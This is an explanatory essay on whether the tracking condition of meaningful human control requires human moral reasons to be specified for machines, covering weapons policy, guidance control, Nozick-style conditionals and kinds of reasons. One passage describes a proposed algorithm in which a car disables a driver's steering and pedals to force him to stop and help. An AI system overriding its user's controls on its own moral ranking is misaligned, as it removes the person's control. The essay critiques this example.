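# Does a formal tracking condition require human moral reasons to be specified for a machine?

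## The tracking condition and what it leaves open

Meaningful human control is control over an automated system that keeps humans properly responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. It has since spread to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring software. On an influential philosophical account, a system is under such control only if its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation, a requirement called the tracking condition. Engineers and logicians would like to state this condition exactly enough to check whether a given machine meets it, but it is unclear how much about human moral reasons someone would have to specify first.

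### From weapons policy to a theory of control

*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation concerned with preventing harm from weapons, was an early call for the principle. The British government had promised Parliament that weapon systems would always remain under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less clear. It described the move from an unmanned aircraft that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this would be lawful if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Article 36 replied that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control alone excludes very little. The organisation asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. Planners would need adequate information about the target,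 the context and the effects, a human operator would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

The same paper touches on the difficulty that later troubled the theorists. The law of war forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Ministry had treated this rule as a hard problem for software. Article 36 argued that nobody can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive, and that deciding this requires a moral judgement.

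*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), records that people were already using the phrase "meaningful human control" without the qualifier "over individual attacks". Some took the object of control to be the weapon system, others its critical functions. Diplomats have still not fixed the meaning. The December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group on these weapons, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the two wordings as interchangeable. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument, without a mandate to negotiate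 a binding treaty.

Much of the worry behind the phrase concerns responsibility. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. A standard example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed in 2018 by an automated test vehicle operated by Uber. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists the candidates for blame: the vehicle's designers, its software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who let it onto public roads, and Uber itself. In a gap, several parties look responsible, but none seems to have had the knowledge and control that responsibility ordinarily requires. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, but one can want clear lines of responsibility without settling that question.

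Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out to supply the missing theory of meaningful human control. They observed that policy-makers and designers had agreed on the principle without knowing what it meant, and so could not derive regulations or design guidelines from it. Requiring a human "in the loop" would not be enough, since that human's whole task might be to press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They looked for a richer notion of control in the philosophy of free will.

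### Guidance control and its two descendants

In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published a theory of guidance control, their term for the control that makes a person morally responsible for an everyday action. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has an ordinary causal explanation. Responsibility depends on the character of the process, or "mechanism", that led to the action.

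The first requirement is that the mechanism be moderately responsive to reasons. Across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it must be able to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and bring the person to act on it. Kozlovski distinguishes these two abilities as receptivity and reactivity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a case that shows why both matter. An agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He acknowledges that he ought to go out and help, but his phobia keeps him indoors. He is receptive to the reason but cannot react to it. Drugs, brain lesions and addiction can excuse people on similar grounds. The test uses situations that did not occur only to reveal a disposition of the actual mechanism, so nobody needs the power to bring those situations about.

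Fischer and Ravizza also required that the mechanism be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of those effects, and both views must be appropriately based on her evidence. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for a random procedure and cannot blame the coin afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons well, but through a mechanism she has grounds to disown.

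Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened the idea, drawing on philosophers who hold that human minds extend into tools and surroundings. If an automated weapon or car is part of the mechanism through which people act, then the two requirements can apply to the whole arrangement of people, devices and interfaces. Fischer and Ravizza's compatibilist theory helps here because it bases responsibility on the quality of the mechanism, which leaves open whether a mechanism that includes a machine is good enough. A theory that based responsibility on a special power only humans have would make any delegation to a machine look like a loss of responsibility.

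Responsiveness to reasons became the tracking condition, which requires a decision-making system under meaningful human control to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate a human from the final effect. Ownership became the tracing condition, which requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for them.

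The same person must have both parts of that understanding. A weapon's programmers might know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders might accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Each group would then have half of what tracing requires, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there would be a responsibility gap even though nobody meant any harm.

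The two conditions are necessary for meaningful human control. They do not guarantee good behaviour, because a person with bad aims can have full control of a system.

### Tracking as a pair of conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven made "responsive" more precise by borrowing from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a viewer of the Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal leaves the room for coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final between the same two men. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer had good evidence for this belief, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had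 lost. Nozick therefore required that a person who knows something would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false.

Put a moral reason in place of the fact and a system's behaviour in place of the belief, and the tracking condition takes this form:

- If reason R held, the system would respond with A.
- If reason R did not hold, the system would not respond with A.

Such a conditional is true when the system does what the second half describes in the situations that make the first half true but are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) reduces the pair to a single test: if the reason changed, a system that tracks it would behave differently.

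Neither line is enough on its own. A car that stops every few metres satisfies the first line, because it would stop if a child ran into the road, but it fails the second, because it would also stop if the road were empty. A car that never brakes satisfies the second line but fails the first. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which rises and falls with the temperature of the room but does not move when only the humidity changes.

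Good results alone do not establish tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take an example from work by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, in which an image classifier separated wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, and the classifier was sorting by snow. It gave right answers on pictures like those it had learned from, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow "wolf". An evaluator who only counts correct answers on familiar pictures will miss this, but would find it by asking what the classifier would do with a different animal against the same background.

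A system under meaningful human control must track the morally relevant facts, such as whether children are present at a target. It must also track the moral reasons of the relevant humans and act on those reasons. A change in the facts often changes the reasons too. If the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. But a system can receive correct sensor data about a scene and still do something no responsible human had reason to do.

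Whether the tracking condition is met can depend on what the humans know, so one cannot tell from the device alone. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a cockpit gauge that always shows ten per cent more fuel than the tank contains. The gauge tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that hasn't been told.

### Three blanks

The two conditionals have an exact form, but R and A are variables, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that their definition does not specify them. They write that whether a system is under meaningful human control depends on whose reasons it should track, which reasons are relevant, and how much responsiveness is sufficient.

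The definition requires only that the agents whose reasons are tracked be human. A system need not follow its operator in all circumstances if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people along the chain, such as designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. According to another footnote, the choice among them cannot be made in advance for all systems, because it requires examining the particular system, its chain of command and the circumstances of its use.

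The choice of whose reasons count can reverse the verdict on whether a machine meets the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasoning that international law requires, which includes necessity, proportionality and the distinction between civilians and combatants. An autonomous weapon left to start attacks in an unstructured environment would therefore be outside meaningful human control. But they also consider a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway, in an unlawful attack that goes as she planned. They say this weapon does satisfy the tracking condition, since it responds to the (wrong) reasons of the person who deployed it. The weapon has the same limitation in both cases, but the first verdict depends on the reasons the law requires and the second on the commander's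 own. The result is less odd than it looks, because it keeps the commander fully culpable, but it shows how little the definition rules out when it doesn't specify whose reasons count.

The word "relevant" leaves just as much to settle. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose all the written traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, though possibly not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. The laws of armed conflict are not relevant to a car, nor are the norms between carer and patient. Kozlovski finds that writers on the subject use "moral reason" as a placeholder for goals, plans, norms, intentions and values alike. A further question is whether the reasons are those that motivate someone or those that really count. He adds that a system has to weigh the reasons it has identified. In his example, a passenger wants to be home in time for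 the football and also wants to arrive alive, so the car should not take sharp bends at high speed to get home sooner. In a case like this, A depends on the balance of several reasons, so specifying R one reason at a time does not yet settle what A should be.

Whether a system is responsive enough depends partly on how reliably it responds. The conditionals do not exclude machine-learning systems with probabilistic outputs, but somebody must then decide how reliable a system has to be to count as tracking for a given purpose. That threshold depends on the setting. A service robot in healthcare should arguably respond more readily to a user's signs of distress than one in a shop. Sufficiency also depends on the range of situations in which the conditionals must hold, and designers can change that range without changing the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle that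 cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if separate lanes ensure that it never meets one.

They say that settling whose and which moral reasons are relevant means settling which principles, norms and values the system is supposed to follow, and they do not present this as a technical detail for engineers to look up. Two people can therefore agree that tracking is necessary for meaningful human control, and agree on everything a particular car does, but still disagree about whether the car meets the condition, because one counts only the written traffic code and the other also counts the courtesies of the road.

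A definition that leaves the relevant reasons unspecified can apply to a surgical robot, a smart home and a military drone, which no single list of reasons would fit. But the reasons still have to be specified at some point. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, most of them engineers and computer scientists, ask how to define the relevant human in a given circumstance, and how a system should recognise a moral reason at all. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of teams of humans and robot swarms, includes a table that translates tracking into design steps, with "decide relevant moral reasons" just before the choice of sensors. Baum and colleagues still say that the framework leaves open which reasons of which agents a system should track, and they hold that the substance of meaningful control depends on the answer.

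### Formalizing a condition and specifying a reason

The definition requires systems to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that users are obliged to check whether a system responds to the moral reasons that apply to them, and that designers are obliged not to make such checks unduly difficult. These requirements are reasons to formalize the tracking condition, which means stating it precisely enough that someone can prove, or test, that a system meets it.

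Whether the reasons themselves can be put into such a form is a separate question. A reason is machine-specifiable if someone can express it in a form that a system or an automated test can use. The duty to stop at a red light is easy to express this way, but the duty not to cause excessive harm to civilians is hard to express if Article 36 is right about the tipping point.

Does formalizing the tracking condition require that its reasons be machine-specifiable? One reason to think so is that a tester who wants to know what a system would do if a reason R held must recognise a case in which R holds and know that A is the right response. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that a system needs a general capacity for moral understanding to track moral reasons. A thermometer tracks temperature without containing any statement of what temperature is. Perhaps a machine could similarly track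 human reasons while people go on judging, case by case, what those reasons are.

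## Where a formal tracking condition needs its reasons stated

Nobody disputes what temperature is or how to check a thermometer, so someone who thinks that moral reasons must be specified for a machine will find the comparison too easy. Here is the case for that view in steps. None of the authors discussed so far gives it in this form, so it is a reconstruction:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it demonstrably and verifiably tracks the relevant human moral reasons.
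2. Nobody can verify that a system tracks a reason without being able to tell when the reason holds and what response it calls for.
3. Anyone who can tell this has a specification of the reason.
4. If the people who test a system need a specification of a reason, the system needs one too.
5. So a system is under meaningful human control only if it contains a specification of the relevant human moral reasons.

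The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 1 only repeats the 2018 definition. But "specification" is ambiguous. It could mean that someone has to state a reason in the wording of the tracking condition, state it in a test of whether a particular system meets that condition, or encode it in the machine. One can accept any of these demands without accepting the others. This division is also part of the reconstruction.

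### In the condition

A will can leave a house to "my eldest surviving child" without naming anyone. Lawyers can explain exactly what the will requires before they know who that child is, but they can't transfer the house until they find out.

The tracking condition can work in the same way. Let s be a situation that a system might face, and let f(s) be the response that the relevant moral reasons, taken together, call for in s. The system tracks those reasons if it would respond with f(s) in every situation s within a given range. This definition is exact even if nobody has specified any moral reasons.

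Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use conditionals that take one reason at a time, rather than a function like f. This causes a problem when two reasons call for the same response. Suppose a car stops at a red light while a child is crossing. The car would rightly stop even without the child, so it fails the conditionals when we apply them to the child alone. It passes with f, because the red light is enough to call for stopping.

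Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, applies a tracking condition to something other than morality. He asks whether scientists keep control of research that relies on machine learning. In his version, an instrument, a method or a whole project must respond to the methodological standards that its discipline accepts. When biologists copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, for example, each step has to follow their community's current benchmarks. The condition keeps its form when methodological standards replace moral reasons, but the comparison is limited because biologists have written down most of their benchmarks.

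### In the test

The 2018 definition requires a system to track moral reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Somebody therefore has to be able to show that the system tracks them, which is why the reasons need to be stated. If the definition required only tracking, a system could meet it without anyone knowing.

Ratti is stricter still, holding that tracking fails whenever nobody can establish that the system is aligned with the standard. In one of Ratti's examples, a neural network sorts medical images into "cancer" and "non-cancer" by using non-medical information in the images. Often nobody can say in human terms what such a network is using. On Ratti's view, two identical networks could get different verdicts if scientists had a good way to inspect only one of them.

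Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system that coordinates with nearby aircraft and makes the plane swerve to safety. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots normally defer to the system in split-second emergencies, but may overrule it if, for example, the pilot of the other plane has obviously overruled his. A pilot should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit controls allow him to do what he ought to do. The tester has to know that the other pilot's behaviour is a reason to overrule the system, and what manoeuvre the pilot should then make. Without that knowledge, a tester could record everything the aircraft does and still not know whether it had passed.

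So premise 2 is right. Premise 3 is right only if a "specification" requires very little. A driving examiner can fail a candidate for passing too close to a cyclist without having a formula for "too close". She needs the value of f only in the situations that come up during the test, and she can supply it by looking. If a specification must be a written statement that would let somebody else work out the verdict, she doesn't have one, and premise 3 is false.

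An examiner's judgment may not be enough, for two reasons. First, "demonstrably" suggests showing something to other people. If two examiners disagree about the cyclist, neither has demonstrated much until they explain their verdicts, which means starting to state reasons. Second, a logician may want a proof that the system responds correctly throughout a range of situations. A test needs verdicts only on the sampled situations, but a proof usually needs some general description of f, because the logician cannot ask an examiner about every situation in the range. How much people have to write down therefore depends partly on whether they want a test or a proof.

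### In the machine

Premise 4 moves the specification from the tester to the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define tracking as a relation between the human capacity to respond to moral reasons and what the system does, so humans can be the ones who recognise the reasons. Premise 4 can still seem obvious, because it is natural to think of responding to a reason as recognising it and then acting on it. People do respond to reasons this way, and the agoraphobic from the previous section does recognise the reason to help. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe tracking in roughly the same way, as a system's recognising human moral intentions and carrying them out.

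Some table saws have a brake that stops the blade when it touches something that conducts electricity as skin does. The saw would stop if a hand touched the blade but keep running if only dry wood did. In these cases, the saw tracks the operator's reason not to lose a finger, though nobody had to encode what a finger is or why people want to keep their fingers. The tracking is imperfect because very wet wood can also trigger the brake, but a tester can discover this by trying wet wood.

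Sometimes the response to a reason lies outside the machine. If separate lanes keep automated cars apart from cyclists, the road builders have responded to the reason to protect the cyclists. The design steps in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* also leave the reasons with people, and equip the machine with sensors for the facts relevant to those reasons.

The philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents fits these cases. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, implicit agents have automatic ethical reactions to given situations, while we can think of explicit agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". The tracking conditionals concern only what a system would do, so an implicit agent can satisfy them as long as its reactions are right across the required range.

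Premise 4 gains no support from the idea that a device must in some sense represent whatever it reliably follows. Philosophers have debated this idea using the governor of a steam engine, which has two spinning arms that rise as the engine speeds up and so close the valve that feeds it steam. Timothy van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor works without representations, which would mean that it tracks the engine's speed without representing it. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms represents the speed. If he is right, representation requires so little that a metal arm can do it, and nobody had to write a specification of speed for the arm to follow.

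A more serious objection comes from a theorem about AI agents. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal and acts in a finite environment it can fully observe. A goal may be a chain of sub-goals or a choice between such chains. They prove that if the agent achieves all goals of up to n steps nearly as often as the best possible agent, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct how the environment responds to actions.

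The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a maintenance robot may either repair a machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault. Since the robot is competent, its choice is evidence about which plan is more likely to succeed, and a long series of such choices narrows down the underlying probabilities. Let p be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, and let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best agent. Then the reconstructed probability is wrong by at most

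√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For p = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, this comes to 0.1. The result holds however the engineers built or trained the agent. Richens and colleagues prove that we can learn nothing useful about these probabilities from agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action, even if they perform perfectly.

A capable planner therefore can't be as simple inside as a thermometer. The theorem does not establish a parallel result for morality, that any system which responded properly to moral reasons across a wide range of situations would contain a model of those reasons. It concerns how the environment behaves, and the agent receives its goals from outside, written in a formal language. If the parallel result did hold, the conclusion of the numbered argument would be true in a weak sense, because someone could in principle extract the reasons from the system's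 behaviour. But the system might still have acquired its model in training, without anyone having specified the reasons.

Baum and colleagues give a practical argument for stating reasons to AI agents that carry out long series of actions on a person's behalf. A manager who delegates to a human employee can rely on the employee's professional upbringing and unwritten knowledge of how the organisation works, and can correct misunderstandings in conversation. None of this is reliably available with an AI agent, so they conclude that the person must make her plans, values and role commitments explicit beforehand, in a form the agent can track. This may well be right, but it depends on what other means of guiding the agent are available, so it does not follow from the tracking condition alone. They also point out that writing the reasons down is not enough if no available mechanism can make the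 agent responsive to them. For example, a car could have the whole traffic code in its memory and still drive through red lights.

So premise 4 is false as a general claim. Some machines may still need encoded reasons because their designers have no better way to make them respond.

### What happens if the reasons stay blank

The definition of tracking can leave f unspecified, but judging whether a particular machine meets it requires specifying f. If f(s) is defined as whatever a system would do in s, then any system that behaves regularly tracks f perfectly. The original conditionals have the same problem if R is "the input is of the kind to which this system responds with A". If R can be anything, every regular system tracks something, and the condition excludes only erratic behaviour.

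Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not make this argument from emptiness, and they always restrict the reasons to relevant human moral ones. But their example of the wolves and huskies illustrates it well, especially in the original experiment, which differs from their retelling. They write that the classifier sorts new pictures "unfailingly", but the original classifier made mistakes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained it badly, using only 20 images, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. Of the ten predictions the researchers showed to people, two were wrong, one for a husky in the snow and one for a wolf without it.

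This classifier fails the tracking test if R is "the animal is a wolf", but passes if R is "there is snow or a light background at the bottom", because that is what it responded to in all 60 images. Its behaviour is the same in both cases. It is a bad classifier only because somebody wanted to identify the animals, and someone sorting holiday photographs by season might find it quite useful.

The researchers tested whether people could detect the problem by showing the ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Ten of them trusted the classifier despite its two errors, and only 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them the same pictures with explanations that marked the parts of each image behind the prediction. This time three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow. Some of the improvement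 may have come from seeing the pictures a second time. Still, more than half of a trained group at first missed a rival reason that was visible in the pictures, and a tester who hasn't thought of snow is unlikely to look for a picture of a husky in snow.

Philosophers of mind call a similar difficulty the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* discusses a mental symbol "X" that can be caused by dogs but also by blows to the head. If a symbol meant whatever caused it, X would mean "dog or blow to the head", and nobody could use it mistakenly. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987 that the mistaken uses depend on the correct ones, but not the other way round. His idea was about minds, but it can also be applied to the classifier. The classifier answers "wolf" for wolves only because of the snow, but it gives that answer for snow with or without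 a wolf, so its answer is about snow. Fodor's idea reduces the number of things that a system counts as tracking, but it gives no reason to think that the classifier should have tracked the animal.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the system has to track whether children are present at a target. Suppose it relies on a sensor that reports children whenever it detects a short figure. Its reports would be correct at many targets, but it would also report a crouching adult as a child and miss a tall fourteen-year-old. The system would still satisfy the formal tracking condition if R were "a short figure is present".

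Suppose that engineers fix this, and the sensor does detect children. Let R be "children are present" and let A be "attack". A weapon that attacked when, and only when, children were present would be doing something monstrous, yet it would satisfy both conditionals. So a condition that named the right fact would not be enough, and somebody would still have to add that the presence of children counts against the attack.

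The words "relevant moral" rule out both the short figures and the monstrous weapon only because whoever applies them makes a value judgement. This judgement has to go well beyond the thought that children matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their condition is not morally neutral, but their statement that one could "in principle" consider the young men with explosives a legitimate target leaves open whether one should. If a child is carrying the explosives, the same feature may not count in the same way, and some philosophers, called holists, think that reasons in general depend on context like this. Someone must also decide how certain the sensor has to be before the weapon holds back, and whether the weapon should then cancel the attack or ask the commander. The answers to these questions cannot be derived from the form of the conditionals.

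### Three ways to fill the blank

People can supply f through a list, judged cases or a procedure. This classification does not come from any of the sources either, although the literature has examples of each method.

In a specification by list, people write down in advance which reasons count and how to weigh them. For the weapon, a list might forbid any attack when the probability that children are present exceeds a certain figure, and include any considerations that can override this. The people who write the list have to do all of the moral thinking beforehand, even about situations that nobody has met yet. Other people can then inspect and criticise the list, and a logician can use it in a proof. But the tester may rely on the same list as the designer. If that list omits a relevant reason, such as that a fighter is trying to surrender, the system can pass every test and still fail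 to track that reason.

With judged cases, people decide what the right response would be in particular situations, without having to state a rule. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) compares a driving model's choices with those that experts recommend for the same scene. This requires less theory than a list, but somebody has to choose the judges and the cases, and the verdicts never settle cases outside the set. If only five yes-or-no features of a situation could matter, there would be 32 kinds of situation. If people judged 20 of them as "attack" or "don't attack", 12 would remain, and there would be 4,096 ways to complete the verdicts. The wolves and huskies show how badly this can go. The labels on the 20 training images were correct, but they fitted "snow" just as well as "wolf", because the researchers had left out the cases that would have distinguished the two.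 So the emptiness problem returns on a smaller scale. The remedy is to judge cases in which rival rules would give different verdicts, but someone has to suspect those rivals first.

A specification by procedure states how to find the reasons, rank them, refer them to a human or revise them. Baum and colleagues propose something close to this for AI agents. They think that requiring a person to list all her plans, values and norms in advance would bring back the problem they want to solve. Instead, she writes down what she can, says when the agent should consult a human, and revises the document after seeing what the agent has done. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week its refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision. The leader cares a great deal about mentoring,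 so if she saw this pattern she would reject it and could add what she had left out of the document.

This requires fewer moral answers beforehand, but people still have to decide who may give those answers, who may change them and who will look at the results. They also have to be available later, and to accept that some students will miss their meetings before anyone notices. In the simplest procedure, the machine asks a human before every action and does what she says. A logician could prove, without knowing her reasons, that such a machine always follows her answer. But there would be little point in delegating to it, so most designers will want it to ask only in difficult cases, and then somebody has to specify which cases those are.

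## Whose reasons, and which kind, would have to be specified

The tracking condition could refer to a driver's wish to brake or to the duty to help the victims of an accident. Engineers can easily build a car that responds to the wish, because the driver expresses it by pressing a pedal, but a car that responds to the duty is much harder to build. So the difficulty of specifying human reasons for a machine depends on which reasons are meant. Two distinctions matter: how far a reason is from the action it explains, and whether it merely motivates someone or really counts in favor of acting.

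### From the brake pedal to the plan of getting home

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, worried that designers who had to look for "relevant" reasons without a framework would choose arbitrarily. They proposed ordering reasons by how closely each one influences a system's behaviour. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer, brake or accelerate now, are close to a single action, while distal reasons, such as the plan to drive home, are further from it. Values and social norms are more distal still. The idea comes from philosophers of action, who noticed that one action can have many correct explanations. For example, a car turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, but also because she wants to go home, get to bed early and do well at work the next day.

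A reason's place on the scale depends on time and complexity. Proximal reasons usually come just before the behaviour, and they have no simpler parts. The plan to drive home comes earlier and consists of many smaller intentions about roads, turns and speeds. Only the relative order matters. If somebody on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason for what the vehicle does, even though the signal takes around 14 minutes to arrive.

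Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to dual-mode vehicles, which a person can either drive or switch to an automated mode. Their main example is the Tesla that hit a lorry in 2016 while on autopilot, killing its driver. Such a car tracks the driver's proximal reasons very well. It turns when he turns the wheel and slows when he brakes, and it would have stopped in time if he had braked early enough. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to track this intention in two ways. It did not detect that he was in no state to take over, and then it did not detect the lorry. A car designed around his plan could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to react to its warnings. In Baum and colleagues' version, a car can brake, merge and yield to pedestrians faultlessly and still fail to track the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

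Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that designing for distal reasons is far more complex than designing for proximal ones and involves more variables. Proximal reasons are also easier to encode because the car receives only the driver's decision. By the time she presses the brake, she has looked at the road and decided that she should slow down. R is "the pedal is down" and A is "slow down", and a mechanic can check both conditionals in a garage. No pedal corresponds to a distal reason such as "get me home safely". Many combinations of turns and speeds would carry out that plan, and it may take a whole journey to see whether the car has done so.

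Automation also removes the reasons that were easy to encode. A passenger in a self-driving car, like one in a taxi, usually has no intention about exactly when the car should brake. The car has to compute when to brake from the passenger's more distal reasons.

Difficulty depends on how much judgement it takes to get from the reason to the response. Distal reasons usually require more, but distance is only a rough guide. A speed limit comes from the government, at the far end of the scale, but it is just a number. Letting a particular pedestrian cross requires a judgement about whether she wants to cross, even though that reason is close to the action.

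Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch an algorithm with two rules. The system responds to a proximal reason if and only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that pass this test it responds to the most proximal. They illustrate the algorithm with two stories. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives herself home through thick fog. Driving straight on would conflict with her plan to get home safely, so her car swerves around a wreck she cannot see. John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help but tries to accelerate away. The car disables his steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help, because the duty to rescue is more distal than his plan to go home.

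These rules are attractive because a designer needs to know only the order of the reasons and which of them conflict. But they give priority to reasons further from the action, and distance alone does not make a reason more important. Suppose that a driver plans to be home by six and then feels like stopping to watch the sunset. The car could not stop unless it treated her wish as a change of plan. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that other algorithms could put individual freedom first, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. So the scale helps designers arrange reasons, but they must first choose which reasons to include.

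### Reasons that move people and reasons that count

Veluwenkamp points out that the items on this scale (intentions, plans, goals, values and norms) are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person takes herself to be acting on. Veluwenkamp follows Donald Davidson in treating it as a mental state, a belief paired with a desire. A normative reason is a consideration that counts for or against an action, whether or not it moves anyone. On the dominant view, normative reasons are facts.

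In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. This is her motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella. Her mistake is then about the weather, but people can also be mistaken about what counts as a reason, such as by failing to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. If Alida wrongly expected rain, a robot that tracked her motivating reasons would pack the umbrella, while one that tracked her normative reasons would leave it at home.

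This distinction is independent of the proximal-distal scale. A driver may turn right because she thinks this is her exit, when her exit is the next one. She may also be wrong that an early night will help her at work, a much more distal reason. In both cases she has a motivating reason but not the corresponding normative one.

According to Veluwenkamp, earlier writers on the tracking condition had in mind motivating reasons or something close to them. Simeon Calvert and colleagues, for example, defined "reasons" in 2018 as "any factor that can motivate and explain human behavior". The ambiguity remains in later work. Liu and Xu describe tracking as uncovering the human will behind a system, but also say that it requires a design to reflect the relevant principles, norms and values. Kozlovski mentions the distinction but leaves open which kind of reason the condition concerns.

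Veluwenkamp argues for normative reasons from the theories of responsibility that inspired the tracking condition. A drug addict, for example, is not responsible for taking a drug if she cannot resist her desire for it. She acts on a motivating reason, because she wants the high and believes that the drug will produce it. But she cannot act on her good reasons to stop, such as that she would have a better life and more friends. If control required only responsiveness to motivating reasons, she would be in control, so these theories must be about normative reasons. The tracking condition gets part of its plausibility from them, so it must be about normative reasons too. The heating in a smart home, for instance, should respond to the occupant's reasons and not to her reasoning, which may be bad.

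The argument is convincing about people, but its implications for machines are less clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include human operators in the system whose behaviour should vary with moral reasons. In an ordinary car, the brakes respond to the driver's decision, and the driver responds to the child in the road. The driver and the car together track a normative reason, although the brakes track only a motivating one. So Veluwenkamp could be right about the whole system even if some devices in it need to track only what people want. But this works only while a competent person is making the decisions, which was not the case in the 2016 Tesla.

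### Reasons that belong to everyone

If tracking is about normative reasons, Veluwenkamp argues, it conflicts with some well-known moral theories. His argument has three premises:

1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play this role.

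He concludes that meaningful human control, as its proponents first defended it, is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

A reason is agent-relative if a full statement of it has to refer back to the person whose reason it is. Otherwise it is agent-neutral. A man's reason to visit his mother is agent-relative if it is that she is *his* mother, but agent-neutral if it is only that the visit would produce happiness. In the second case, he would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much. Classical utilitarians think everyone should maximise happiness, so for them all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many other consequentialists, who judge actions by their consequences, agree. Some deontologists disagree, and think a person has a reason not to steal even if her refusal would lead other people to steal more.

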